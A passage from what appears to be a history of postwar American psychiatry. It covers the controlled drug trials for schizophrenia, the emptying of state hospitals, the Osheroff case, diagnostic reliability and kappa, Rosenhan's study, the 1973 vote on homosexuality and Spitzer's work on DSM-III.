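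Analysts believed that medication only prepared patients for the real treatment, psychotherapy. This view implied, though analysts seldom said so, that patients who received both should do clearly better than patients who received medication alone. Psychiatrists had to learn how to run a fair trial before they could test this.

### How psychiatrists learned to test a drug

NIMH took up drug testing under pressure from mental health activists. Led by the journalist-turned-lobbyist Michael Gorman, they urged Congress to pay for the research, and in 1956 Felix agreed to set up a Psychopharmacology Service Center. He hired a young psychiatrist, Jonathan Cole, to lead the work. Cole co-wrote *Antipsychotic Drugs*, so his praise for the drugs and the trials is partly praise for his own career. His staff had to settle questions that now seem elementary, such as how long to wait for an improvement,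 how to measure it, and whether patients who had already taken a drug could take part.

Casey, Bennett and colleagues complained in *Drug Therapy in Schizophrenia* (1960) that relatively few of the existing studies had adequate controls, and that those that did were often small or contradicted one another. Studies without controls reported consistently better results. Mepazine, a chemical relative of chlorpromazine, looked effective in early uncontrolled studies but did worse than chlorpromazine in all four trials that compared them. Sceptics made the opposite mistake when they gave patients too low a dose of an effective drug and concluded that it did not work.

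Cole and others combined several precautions against these errors. They assigned patients to treatments at random, so that doctors could not put the most promising patients in the drug group. The comparison patients took a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. This controlled for the patients' hopes and for improvement that would have happened anyway or that came from other care on the ward. Neither the patients nor the people who rated them knew who was taking what. This is known as double-blinding, and it was needed partly because a nurse who believed in the drug might see improvement where there was none.

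Not every controlled study in these years favoured the drugs. *A Controlled Study of the Short-Term Differential Treatment of Schizophrenia* (1958) found that patients did best when a clinician chose the treatment to suit the individual. It concluded that it was premature to abandon psychotherapy, electroshock and insulin coma for the new tranquillisers, as many hospitals were already doing. Most analysts would have welcomed this conclusion, but larger trials soon made it hard to argue that the drugs were just one option among many.

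*Treatment of Schizophrenic Reactions with Phenothiazine Derivatives* (1960) reported a Veterans' Administration study of 640 newly admitted schizophrenic men in 35 hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned the men to twelve weeks of phenobarbital, a sedative, or one of five phenothiazines, the chemical family that includes chlorpromazine. All five phenothiazines generally did better than phenobarbital, which was a tougher comparison than a placebo because a drug that merely sedated people would not have beaten it. About a quarter of the men (168) did not complete the study, which leaves some doubt about the size of the benefit.

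NIMH's own trial of patients with acute schizophrenia followed in 1964. *National Institute of Mental Health Collaborative Studies in Psychopharmacology* (Katz, 2014) reports that Cole ran it with Gerald Klerman and Solomon Goldberg in public, private and university hospitals across the country. Because the hospitals varied, nobody could attribute the result to one unusually good or bad ward. By Davis and Cole's account, about 75 per cent of the patients on phenothiazines improved significantly, while a quarter of those on placebo showed moderate or marked improvement. Half the placebo patients stayed the same or got worse. If the groups were alike to begin with, roughly 50 of every 100 patients on the drugs improved because of them.

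Many patients in the placebo group developed new symptoms even while they were having individual or group therapy, and the drugs prevented this. The researchers had not assigned the psychotherapy at random, so this is weaker evidence against psychotherapy than the placebo comparison is for the drugs. Still, an analyst could no longer reasonably say that the drugs worked only because doctors believed in them. *Capsule 23*, from INHN, an international network of historians of the field, treats the VA and NIMH trials as conclusive on this point.

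Controlled trials may, in the long run, have hurt the analysts as much as the drugs did. Before such trials, according to Davis and Cole, psychiatrists judged new treatments by the testimonials of supporters and the criticism of opponents, in disputes that sometimes resembled religious controversies. The FDA now insisted on controlled studies of drugs, and from the mid-1960s researchers ran more and more controlled studies of psychotherapy. Psychiatrists who had learned to look for a placebo group were bound to notice that an analyst's case report had no comparison group.

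### Philip May's trial

In 1968 the psychiatrist Philip May published a trial that tested the analysts' prediction. His 228 patients were in hospital with schizophrenia for the first time. He randomly assigned each to one of five treatments: psychodynamic therapy, drugs, both together, electroshock, or ordinary ward care, which psychiatrists call milieu therapy. Patients in psychotherapy had two hours a week for a year. The table shows the number of patients in four of the groups and the proportion released from hospital during the study, using Davis and Cole's round figures.

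| Treatment | Patients | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Ward care only | 43 | 65% |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 46 | 70% |
| Drugs | 48 | 90% |
| Drugs and psychodynamic therapy | 44 | 95% |

The other 47 patients had electroshock. They did better than the patients who had psychotherapy without drugs, though their symptoms improved less than those of the patients on drugs.

Psychotherapy without drugs had almost no detectable effect. At these rates, about 32 of the 46 patients given psychotherapy alone went home, and about 30 would have gone home with ward care alone. Drugs made a far larger difference. A hospital that withheld them in order to give psychotherapy was probably keeping some patients who could have left.

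The comparison between the two drug groups tests the claim about "real work". The release rate was five percentage points higher with psychotherapy added, or about two patients in a group of this size, and chance could easily produce that difference. May also found no advantage in the patients' symptoms. But his trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points in the release rate to a rise of about 16. Psychotherapy also had little room to raise the rate, because 90 per cent of patients on drugs alone went home. And release is a crude measure, because it doesn't show how well patients lived afterwards.

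### The objection about inexperienced therapists

The psychologists Bertram Karon and Gary VandenBos objected in 1970 that May's therapists had too little experience. There was some basis for this. The investigators in *A Study of Psychotherapeutic Relationships Between Physicians and Schizophrenic Patients* had found that patients' success depended largely on which doctor treated them. Patients did better with doctors who took an active personal part than with those who were passive or relied on interpretation. (That is hardly a recommendation for the classical analyst, who interprets and otherwise says little.)

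If the objection was right, the therapy was of limited use, because a treatment that only a few gifted people can give was not going to help several hundred thousand patients in state hospitals. But it might still have worked in the right hands, and researchers could find out by repeating the trial with better therapists.

Karon and VandenBos ran such a trial themselves, with twelve patients in each of three groups, and reported that psychotherapy did better than drugs. Mueser and Berenbaum point out that it had only two experienced therapists. One treated patients who had psychotherapy alone and the other treated patients who also had drugs, so any difference between these groups might have been due only to the therapists. The patients who had drugs alone also went to a different hospital. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the result came from the treatment.

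Lester Grinspoon and colleagues had senior psychoanalysts treat a small group of chronically ill patients for two years. The patients deteriorated when the researchers replaced their drug with a placebo. Davis and Cole report that patients on the drug seemed more involved with their analysts and more aware of the outside world, including President Kennedy's death, although some analysts had worried that medication might make patients unresponsive to psychotherapy. This supported the analysts who thought drugs could help a patient take part in therapy. However, the patients who had both treatments did no better than a comparison group who had only drugs. Grinspoon had not formed this group at random, and patients this ill may have been beyond the help of any therapist.

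John Gunderson, Alfred Stanton and colleagues reported the strongest of the later trials in 1984. They used highly experienced therapists and gave all the patients drugs. One group of 43 had two hours a week of insight therapy adapted from the work of Frieda Fromm-Reichmann, a well-known analyst of schizophrenic patients. The second group, of 52, met a therapist for an average of about 36 minutes a week to work on practical problems, such as difficulties at home. Over two years the groups did not differ in symptoms, but the second group spent less time in hospital and more time employed.

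Gunderson and his colleagues thought the two groups had done about equally well in most respects. Mueser and Berenbaum read the same figures as a clear defeat for insight therapy, and they seem right about time in hospital and employment. Even a tie would have been awkward for the analysts, since their patients had received more than three times as much therapy. But 42 per cent of the patients dropped out, and no group received drugs alone, so the trial can't show whether either therapy added anything to the medication.

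The study also found weak evidence that insight therapy did harm. At McLean Hospital, one of the three sites, patients who stayed longer in insight therapy spent fewer days in full-time work, with a correlation of −0.75 (where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). For practical therapy the correlation was +0.44. But the pattern did not appear at the other sites and may be due to chance in a small sample. The researchers also had not assigned patients to longer or shorter treatment.

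Mueser and Berenbaum called for a moratorium on psychodynamic treatment of schizophrenia. They had an alternative to promote, since Mueser worked on training patients in social skills, and they conceded that only May's trial had properly compared drugs alone with drugs plus psychodynamic therapy. They argued that doctors should first offer treatments that had done well in trials, and no sound trial had shown psychodynamic therapy doing well for these patients. This argument does not depend on proof that the therapy was harmful.

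### The patients of Chestnut Lodge

Analysts had tried hardest to treat schizophrenia at Chestnut Lodge, a private hospital in Rockville, Maryland. Fromm-Reichmann had worked there, and the Lodge could give patients intensive therapy for years. If inexperienced therapists or short treatment explained May's result, the Lodge's patients should have done better than his.

In 1984 Thomas McGlashan, a psychiatrist at Chestnut Lodge, reported on 163 of its schizophrenic patients, who had stayed for more than three years on average. About fifteen years after leaving, two-thirds of them were functioning marginally or worse. McGlashan concluded that "we still have not improved much on Kraepelin's work", which dated from before either psychoanalysis or drugs could have helped.

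The Lodge study had no comparison group, so its patients might have done even worse elsewhere. A study from Vermont makes this harder to believe. Harding, Brooks and colleagues followed 269 patients from the back wards of a state hospital, where the staff kept people they had little hope for. The hospital released them in the mid-1950s with a programme of practical rehabilitation. Twenty to twenty-five years later, between half and two-thirds had improved considerably or recovered. The two groups of patients differed in other ways, and the two studies measured recovery differently, so the comparison can't show that rehabilitation works better than psychoanalysis. But the Lodge's results show no sign that years of expensive therapy had changed the course of the illness.

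McGlashan's report and Gunderson's trial came too late to explain the analysts' loss of leadership. May's results were available in 1968, when analysts or their sympathisers still ran most departments. Meanwhile, the mental hospitals were emptying, which affected far more psychiatrists than any trial did.

### The emptying of the hospitals

Mayes and Horwitz give the number of patients in state mental hospitals for 1955, 1965 and 1980, and Harrington gives similar figures for 1977 and 1994.

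| Year | Patients | Change since 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 559,000 | |
| 1965 | 475,000 | −15% |
| 1977 | 160,000 | −71% |
| 1980 | 138,000 | −75% |
| 1994 | about 70,000 | −87% |

Between 1965 and 1980 the population fell by 71 per cent. (Mayes and Horwitz put this fall at almost 60 per cent, which does not match their own counts.)

The trials are much better proof that the drugs worked than the decline in the number of hospital patients, which Davis and Cole considered perhaps the most convincing proof. Chlorpromazine spread through the hospitals in the mid-1950s, but over the next ten years the number of patients fell by only about 8,400 a year. In the fifteen years after that it fell by about 22,500 a year, although the main drugs were the same. The drugs probably made it possible to release many of these patients, but something else must have determined when the hospitals released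 them.

The state hospitals emptied largely because of policy and money. Reformers had wanted to replace them since 1946, when *Life* magazine published photographs of patients in restraints and bare, filthy rooms. Many psychiatrists also hoped that civilians, like the army's wartime patients, would recover faster close to the people they knew. In 1963 President Kennedy promised that new drugs would allow most of the mentally ill to return to "a useful place in society", and signed a law to fund community mental health centres. In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for the old and the poor. Medicaid helped pay for elderly patients in nursing homes but not for most adults in mental hospitals, so states could save money by moving patients out. Civil rights lawyers also made it harder to commit patients against their will.

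The psychiatrists who led this reform were not biological psychiatrists. Harrington explains that NIMH's leaders saw the drugs as a tool for managing patients, keeping them stable enough for the community care they believed in. Like the analysts, they had fitted medication into their existing approach. But the government built fewer centres than planned and often staffed them poorly, while state governors were glad to cut their hospital budgets. Many patients stopped taking drugs that made them feel ill. By the late 1970s, large numbers were living in cheap boarding houses, in jail or on the street, and the luckier ones were living with their parents.

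Psychoanalysis had very little to offer these people. A man of twenty-five might leave hospital after three weeks, hear voices whenever he stopped his pills, drink, and forget appointments. He would need someone to find him a room and check that he was taking his medication, but an analyst would ask him to come several times a week for years, pay for it, and talk frankly about his childhood. Mayes and Horwitz write that psychiatrists in office practice were badly prepared for such patients and were often reluctant to treat them, especially if they drank or used drugs.

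Psychiatrists who treated severely ill patients turned to drugs. By the late 1970s, it was unusual for a psychiatrist not to prescribe, and three-fifths of psychoanalysts prescribed too. An analyst who prescribed could still believe that therapy was the real treatment, but Scull notes that by the mid-1970s people were asking what patients gained from adding long and expensive analysis to a drug. Research money was also drawing university departments towards laboratory research. A psychiatry that disdained diagnosis was of no use to the drug companies, which needed groups of patients with the same diagnosis to test their products on.

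### The mothers

Analysts' theory of what caused schizophrenia also made them enemies. In 1948 Fromm-Reichmann wrote that the schizophrenic's distrust of other people came from rejection in early life, usually by a "schizophrenogenic" mother, meaning one who causes schizophrenia in her child. The idea that parents damage their children's minds did not originate with her and was central to postwar psychiatry. But she and her followers applied it to the most disabling mental illness, and doctors told mothers that they were to blame for their children's condition.

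The theory that mothers caused the illness lacked the comparison that Grünbaum demanded for neurosis, between the families of people who have the illness and the families of people who don't. A good clinician might still have come to believe it, because patients described cold or domineering mothers, and the mothers seemed anxious and controlling when they came in. But by then a mother had spent years with a child who heard voices and may have tried to kill himself, so her behaviour could have been a result of the illness rather than its cause. Descriptions of these mothers also ranged from rejecting to overprotective, which would cover many women with healthy children.

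In 1966 the psychiatrist Leonard Heston tested whether mothers caused schizophrenia by the way they raised their children. He traced 47 adults who had been separated from their schizophrenic mothers within days of birth. Five had developed schizophrenia, compared with none of 50 adults who had also grown up away from their mothers but whose mothers did not have the illness. If the two groups had the same underlying risk, all five cases would fall in the first group only about 2 per cent of the time. The numbers are small, and something in pregnancy might have contributed. But the schizophrenic mothers had not raised these children, so their parenting could not have caused the illness, and the result strongly suggests that a good part of the risk is inherited.

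Family life can still make a difference once someone is ill. Mueser and Berenbaum describe a 1986 trial by Gerard Hogarty and colleagues of patients on medication whose relatives were highly critical or over-involved. Over a year, 41 per cent of those who had only supportive therapy relapsed. The rate was 19 per cent when the family had treatment that included teaching about the illness, 20 per cent when the patient learned social skills, and zero when they had both. The analysts may therefore have been right that tense households affect patients, but they were wrong to treat that tension as the origin of the illness, and in doing so they drove away the relatives whose help the patients needed.

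By the late 1970s many of these relatives had an adult son or daughter back at home, with little help from the community centres. In 1979 they formed the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill (NAMI). "Remedicalization is what we families want," one of them said that year. If schizophrenia was a brain disease, nobody had to feel guilty about it, and families could ask the government for research and treatment as the relatives of cancer patients did.

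The families had an ally at NIMH in its director, Herbert Pardes. In 1978 Gerald Klerman, who had helped to run the institute's 1964 drug trial, headed the federal agency that oversaw NIMH. He appointed Pardes and told him to turn the institute away from social activism and towards medical research. This change began before NAMI existed, but Pardes needed political support for it. He attended the families' first meeting and was struck by their energy. The families proved very good at raising money and lobbying politicians, and Harrington quotes an unnamed NIMH official who called NAMI "the barracuda that laid the golden egg."

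In 1982 the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey published *Surviving Schizophrenia*, which became a handbook for the families' cause. He told families that they were victims as much as their children were, and that schizophrenia was now definitively known to be a brain disease. The drug trials and adoption studies gave him reason to think so, but "definitively" was too strong, since nobody could point to the disease in a living patient's brain. The great advances in treatment that many families hoped for did not arrive. Harrington argues that the advocates of biology won mostly by appealing to common sense, without any new scientific breakthrough. This describes the campaign fairly but understates how badly the theory of the schizophrenogenic mother had fared by then. The families did not need a finished biological theory to reject it.

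### Osheroff v. Chestnut Lodge

At the beginning of 1979, Raphael Osheroff, a kidney specialist in his early forties, entered Chestnut Lodge with severe depression. He had improved somewhat on an antidepressant but had not kept to the dose. The Lodge's doctors diagnosed a depressive illness and narcissistic personality disorder, a deep-seated disturbance of self-esteem and relationships. They gave him psychotherapy four times a week and no drugs.

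Over seven months he lost about 40 pounds, slept badly and paced the corridors until his feet blistered. When his family protested, the staff held a case conference and decided to continue the same treatment. The family then moved him to Silver Hill, a hospital in Connecticut, where doctors gave him antipsychotic and antidepressant drugs. He improved within three weeks and went home within three months.

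Osheroff sued the Lodge in 1982. An arbitration panel in Maryland found in his favour, but the two sides settled in 1987 before a court could try the case, so there was no judgment that other courts had to follow. The drugs are the most likely explanation for his recovery, because controlled trials had shown that they helped in severe depression and he had been getting worse for months without them. His recovery does not prove that they worked, however, since depressions often lift by themselves and he had also changed hospitals and doctors.

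In 1990 the *American Journal of Psychiatry* published a debate about the case. Klerman, who had been an expert witness for Osheroff, argued that patients have a right to effective treatment, meaning treatment supported by substantial evidence, preferably from controlled trials. He also argued that psychiatrists should tell patients about alternative treatments and reconsider a treatment that has not worked after a reasonable time. He found good evidence for treating severe depression with drugs, but no substantial evidence for treating it with intensive psychotherapy alone.

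Alan Stone, a psychiatrist at Harvard Law School and a former president of the APA, replied that Klerman was trying to turn his own view of science into a legal standard. Malpractice law traditionally protects a doctor who follows a method that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Stone feared that Klerman's rule would let the winning side in a scientific dispute use the courts against the losers. He was right that no court had adopted such a rule, and psychiatrists in 1990 did many useful things that nobody had tested in a trial.

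But Stone's objection is much stronger as a point about law than as a defence of what happened to Osheroff. A doctor may reasonably try an untested treatment first when there is nothing better. At the Lodge, a better treatment was available, yet Osheroff's doctors kept to their theory for seven months while he visibly deteriorated. On Klerman's view, a psychiatrist who withheld a proven drug needed a trial showing that his own treatment worked, even if no trial had gone against it.

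## Unreliable diagnosis and the rewriting of the manual

To test a drug for schizophrenia, researchers need patients who have schizophrenia, and doctors at different hospitals have to mean the same thing by the word. Analysts saw little use in diagnosis, so they could do without such agreement. Studies since the late 1940s had found that psychiatrists often gave the same patient different diagnoses.

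In one of the more careful studies, published in 1962, Aaron Beck and his colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently and choose from the standard list of diagnoses. According to *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, the pairs agreed on a specific diagnosis for 54 per cent of the patients, which was better than in comparable studies. When both psychiatrists felt certain, they agreed 81 per cent of the time. In a companion study, the team looked for the causes of 40 of the disagreements. Patients who changed their stories accounted for only about 5 per cent. Roughly a third came from differences in how the psychiatrists interviewed patients or weighed symptoms, and nearly two-thirds came from the vague or overlapping categories in the manual.

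### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these flatter psychiatrists, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. *Kappa and base rates* explains that most researchers have therefore replaced them with kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two clinicians always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

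Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients and each calls 70 of them schizophrenic. They agree on 70 patients, 55 whom both call schizophrenic and 15 whom neither does. If each had assigned diagnoses at random in the same proportions, both would have called a patient schizophrenic 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and neither would have done so 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), making chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, which means that their 70 per cent agreement is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

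Kappa also depends on how common a diagnosis is. If each psychiatrist had called only 50 patients schizophrenic and they still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.40. A difference in kappa between two studies may therefore reflect differences in their patients as well as in their psychiatrists.

In 1974 Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, and the statistician Joseph Fleiss calculated kappas from the data in the earlier studies of diagnosis. The table gives some of the averages.

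| Diagnosis | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Organic brain syndrome | 0.77 |
| Mental deficiency | 0.72 |
| Alcoholism | 0.71 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 |
| Neurosis | 0.40 |
| Manic-depressive illness | 0.33 |
| Personality disorder | 0.32 |
| Neurotic depression | 0.26 |

Spitzer and Fleiss considered agreement satisfactory only for the three diagnoses where it was highest. They called it fair at best for schizophrenia and poor for most of the rest. Agreement was low for neurosis, the condition analysts mainly treated, but it was also low for manic-depressive illness, one of Kraepelin's great discoveries, so the problem was hardly specific to Freud's categories.

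There is little sign that analysts could agree on which conflict lay behind a patient's symptoms, though an analyst might have said that he cared about the conflict and not the label. In 1966 Philip Seitz described a group of analysts in Chicago who had tried for three years to reach the same interpretations of the same case material and had failed.

### New York and London

Hospital statistics had long shown much more schizophrenia in the United States than in Britain, and much more manic-depressive illness in Britain. In the 1960s a joint American and British team set out to learn whether the patients really differed or psychiatrists in the two countries were diagnosing them differently.

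Robert Kendell and others on the team showed films of the same patients to psychiatrists in both countries and published the results in 1971. The two groups mostly agreed about patients with textbook schizophrenia but disagreed about some of the others. In the most striking case, 69 per cent of the Americans and 2 per cent of the British diagnosed schizophrenia.

The team also examined newly admitted patients in public mental hospitals in New York and London, using a single standard interview and set of definitions. In a 1972 book, John Cooper and his colleagues compared the team's diagnoses with those of the hospitals' own doctors.

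| Patients diagnosed as schizophrenic | New York | London |
|---|---|---|
| By the hospital's doctors | 62% | 34% |
| By the research team | 29% | 35% |

The difference in schizophrenia diagnoses between New York and London nearly vanished when the same team diagnosed patients in both cities. New York's doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia in about twice as many patients as the team did. An American study of "schizophrenia" and a British one might therefore have concerned quite different people. This doesn't show that London's doctors were right, because the team's definitions were close to those that British psychiatrists already used.

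American psychiatrists probably used the word "schizophrenia" broadly partly because of the psychodynamic view that neurosis shades into psychosis. A psychiatrist who held that view could see signs of schizophrenia in a patient who seemed only neurotic. After the FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, this broad usage could harm patients, because a manic patient diagnosed with schizophrenia might never receive the drug.

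Spitzer worked in the department headed by Joseph Zubin, who had organised the comparison. In the interview *A Manual for Diagnosis and Statistics* (2020), Spitzer recalls that the British treated their American colleagues with contempt, as people who did not know how to make a diagnosis. He adds that the results inevitably led to a case for written diagnostic criteria.

### Rosenhan's false patients

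Many people who had never heard of kappa had heard of David Rosenhan, a psychologist at Stanford. In January 1973 he published an article in *Science* about eight healthy people, himself included, who had gone to twelve mental hospitals and said they heard voices saying "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Rosenhan wrote that they otherwise told the truth about their lives and behaved normally once inside. All twelve hospitals admitted them, and eleven diagnosed schizophrenia. They stayed an average of 19 days, and no staff member found them out, although some of the other patients did.

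Staff at a teaching hospital doubted they would make such mistakes, so Rosenhan told them to expect one or more false patients over the next three months. Of the 193 people admitted in that time, 41 were confidently identified as impostors by at least one staff member, but Rosenhan said he had sent nobody.

*Tribute to Robert L. Spitzer* (Decker, 2011) describes the trouble psychiatry was already in. Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist and analyst, called mental illness a myth, sociologists called diagnoses labels for unpopular behaviour, and courts were overruling psychiatrists' advice. Rosenhan's experiment seemed to prove the critics right.

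Rosenhan's conclusion did not follow even if every detail of his account was true. The psychiatrist Seymour Kety remarked that if he secretly drank a quart of blood and then vomited it in an emergency room, the doctors would diagnose a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that medicine cannot recognise ulcers. Spitzer pointed out that the hospitals had discharged the fake patients as "in remission", a phrase doctors seldom used for schizophrenic patients, so they had apparently noticed that the symptoms were gone. The hospitals' diagnoses were also highly reliable, since eleven of the twelve were the same, although all twelve were wrong.

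There are also good reasons to doubt the details of Rosenhan's account. The journalist Susannah Cahalan spent years trying to trace the eight pseudopatients for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). She found Rosenhan's own hospital record, which showed that he had told the doctors much more than he disclosed in *Science*. Admitting him was a reasonable precaution, because he had said that the noises had troubled him for months, that he had put copper pots over his ears to keep them out, and that he had thought about suicide.

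Cahalan could identify only one of the other seven. She also found a ninth volunteer, Harry Lando, whom Rosenhan had left out of his results. Lando liked his hospital and thought it had helped him. Rosenhan wrote that he excluded this man for giving false details about his life, which Rosenhan had also done. Cahalan could not prove that the six missing people never existed, but nobody should now rely on the study. Psychiatrists in 1973 knew none of this, and the article damaged their profession.

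### The vote on homosexuality

In the same year the APA had to decide whether homosexuality was an illness. DSM-II listed it as one, and gay activists had protested at the APA's conventions since 1970. Spitzer, then a junior member of the committee responsible for the manual, was at a meeting on behaviour therapy for homosexuality when activists broke it up. He complained to one of them about the interruption and happened to mention his committee, and the man asked for a hearing. After the activists made their case, the committee's chairman, Henry Brill, told Spitzer that he had got them into this mess and asked him what they should do.

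Spitzer organised a debate at the next APA convention and changed his mind while doing so. He came to think that a condition should count as a mental disorder only if it regularly caused distress or interfered with a person's life. Many homosexual people were content and functioned well, so by that standard homosexuality was not a disorder.

Analysts were the main defenders of the diagnosis, although Freud had not considered homosexuality an illness. Irving Bieber, a New York analyst, had led a large study that traced it to close, controlling mothers and distant fathers. He had a comparison group, which was unusual for an analyst. But all 106 homosexual men and all 100 heterosexual men in the study were patients in analysis, and their analysts filled in the questionnaires. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had avoided this problem in 1957 by testing 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men who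 were not in treatment. Experts who read the test results without names could not tell which men were homosexual. Her samples were small, and she had chosen men who seemed well adjusted, so she could not say how common good adjustment was, but she did show that a man could be homosexual without being psychologically disturbed.

In December 1973 the APA's trustees voted, 13 to 0 with two abstentions, to remove homosexuality as such from the manual. They substituted "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were unhappy about their orientation. (DSM-III renamed this "ego-dystonic homosexuality", and as Psychiatric News' *Robert Spitzer, M.D., Dies at Age 83, Hailed as Pioneering Diagnostician* notes, the revised edition of 1987 dropped it.)

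Bieber and another analyst, Charles Socarides, then helped gather the signatures needed to force a referendum of the APA's members. About 10,000 psychiatrists voted in the spring of 1974; 5,854 (58 per cent) supported the trustees and 3,810 (38 per cent) wanted to restore the diagnosis. Both sides had campaigned. Members received a letter from the candidates for the APA's presidency in favour of the trustees. The letter did not mention that a gay rights organisation had paid for the mailing.

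People ridiculed the winning side for deciding by vote whether homosexuality was an illness, although its opponents had asked for the vote. The ridicule was partly unfair. Astronomers voted in 2006 on whether Pluto is a planet, because observation cannot settle how to define the word. But the astronomers had definitions to vote on, and the APA had none for mental disorder. Mayes and Horwitz quote two critics of psychiatry, Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, who pointed out that psychiatrists had no trouble identifying homosexuals. Psychiatrists could have agreed perfectly on who was homosexual, with a kappa of 1, and still not have known whether homosexuality was a disorder.

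The affair made Spitzer known to the APA's leaders as someone who could get a compromise through. It also made him enemies among the analysts at Columbia, where he had trained.

### Written rules from St. Louis

Eli Robins and his colleagues at Washington University had been working since the 1950s on ways to make diagnosis more reliable, but few psychiatrists had paid attention. The editor of the *American Journal of Psychiatry* accepted their study of suicide but struck out nearly all the diagnoses, which were the point of the article. Robins put them back in the footnotes and captions. At the APA's conventions in the 1960s, organisers scheduled talks on diagnosis for late on the last afternoon, and almost nobody came.

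In about 1967 John Feighner, a resident in the department, proposed an article reviewing the best research on diagnosis. He and five colleagues, including Robins, met for about nine months and ended up writing their own criteria for 14 conditions, which they published in January 1972. To diagnose definite depression, for example, a psychiatrist had to find a low mood and at least five of eight other symptoms, such as poor appetite, trouble sleeping, guilt and thoughts of death. These had to have lasted at least a month, with no other illness that could explain them. A diagnosis of schizophrenia required at least six months of symptoms. Patients who met none of the criteria counted as undiagnosed, a category Robins had introduced so that doctors would not have to guess.

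Rules like these make diagnoses more consistent because two psychiatrists can usually agree on whether a man has been sleeping badly for a month, even if they disagree about whether his sadness has a neurotic quality. But the exact numbers had less scientific basis than they seemed to. The group had adapted its rule for depression from a 1957 study that required six symptoms out of ten. When someone later asked Walter Cassidy, who led the study, why he had chosen six, he said that it had sounded about right. Nobody had tested whether the group's threshold of five symptoms out of eight picked out a real illness better than four or six.

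Robins and his colleagues knew that agreement on a diagnosis was not enough. They also wanted to show that the illness took a similar course in patients with the same diagnosis and that it ran in their families. In one follow-up, about 90 per cent of patients who met an early version of their criteria for hysteria still had the diagnosis six to eight years later. Freud had built his first theories on hysteria, but the St. Louis group identified it by counting symptoms, without asking about psychological conflict.

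Spitzer met Robins in the early 1970s, when an NIMH official brought them together to standardise diagnosis for a large study of depression. With the psychologist Jean Endicott, they expanded Feighner's list into the Research Diagnostic Criteria. Whenever Spitzer and Endicott suggested an addition, Robins asked what the evidence was.

### A job that nobody else wanted

The World Health Organization was preparing a new edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the APA needed to bring its own manual into line. Spitzer lobbied for the job. He recalled that Brill was an elderly hospital director with no interest in it. In 1974, after Brill resigned, the APA put Spitzer in charge of the revision, which took Freud's theory out of the manual. Spitzer credited his appointment to Judd Marmor, an analyst who had publicly denied that homosexuality was an illness and who knew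 him from that dispute.

In a 2006 interview that Lane (2022) published, Spitzer said that he had "graduated but barely" from Columbia's psychoanalytic programme, had never felt comfortable as an analyst and was unsure whether he had helped anyone.

The APA's leaders did not consider the manual important, so they let Robert Spitzer choose his own task force. He chose people he was comfortable with. Several came from St. Louis or had trained there, and Mayes and Horwitz describe most of them as more committed to diagnostic research than to treating patients. The original group included no prominent analyst. By the time clinicians with other approaches joined, the task force had settled its main principles.

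The most important of these was to define disorders by what a clinician could observe, and to mention a cause only when it had been established. DSM-II had described anxiety neurosis in a few sentences. DSM-III replaced this with panic disorder, which required at least three attacks within three weeks and at least four of twelve listed symptoms, and generalised anxiety disorder, for people whose anxiety did not come in attacks. The distinction came from Donald Klein, a task force member, who had noticed in the early 1960s that the antidepressant imipramine stopped patients' panic attacks but not their worry between attacks.

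Spitzer proposed that the manual state that mental disorders are a subset of medical disorders. Psychologists took this as a claim that the field belonged to doctors. The task force voted the phrase down.

Spitzer accepted some of what the analysts wanted. The manual included narcissistic personality disorder because analysts considered it important, although Spitzer thought clinicians could not diagnose it reliably. He recalled that Donald Goodwin, a St. Louis psychiatrist, called borderline personality disorder a ridiculous idea but did not mind the analysts having it as long as the other disorders had proper criteria.

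### Why the analysts were late

The task force had a draft within a year, but analysts did not formally respond until late 1976. Part of the reason seems to be that they paid little attention to the manual. In 1973, Bieber asked what DSM-II was when a colleague telephoned to warn him that the APA was about to remove homosexuality from it.

DSM-I had followed Adolf Meyer's teaching and called most conditions reactions, as in "schizophrenic reaction". DSM-II dropped the word, and psychodynamic psychiatrists did not notice that they had given up one of their ideas. Spitzer told Lane that nobody on the committee had discussed the change, since they were simply copying the ICD. *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (Kawa and Giordano, 2012) reports that the manual's drafters denied that they meant to return to Kraepelin. They said they wanted terms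 that did not commit the user to a view about causes, and Spitzer's task force later gave the same reason for removing "neurosis".

The analysts' indifference was reasonable as long as diagnosis was just paperwork. Once they realised that the new manual might determine what residents learned, they objected strongly. In about 1977 Herbert Pardes, soon to be director of NIMH, led a delegation that told Spitzer his committee did not represent American psychiatry. Spitzer added two analysts, John and William Frosch, but John soon left. William argued that only researchers needed strict criteria and that clinicians should have a separate manual, but nobody else on the task force agreed. Spitzer later described him as "pretty much a token figure".

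APsaA also appointed a committee to meet with Spitzer. Its chairman complained that analysts knew much more about these disorders than the draft contained, and Spitzer invited them to write up one disorder as they would like to see it. The analyst Lawrence Rockland did so. Spitzer remembered the result as an embarrassing text about obsessive-compulsive disorder, full of "anal conflicts". But Lane, who had found Rockland's memo in the APA's archives, reports that it was about anxiety and contained nothing of the kind. Rockland had proposed that a psychiatrist should make the diagnosis from the patient's conflicts and present stresses, once these formed a coherent explanation of why he fell ill.

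This proposal was more thoughtful than Spitzer remembered, but it would not have solved his problem. Two psychiatrists can each find a coherent picture that differs from the other's, as members of Seitz's group in Chicago had done for three years.

### Trials without a rival

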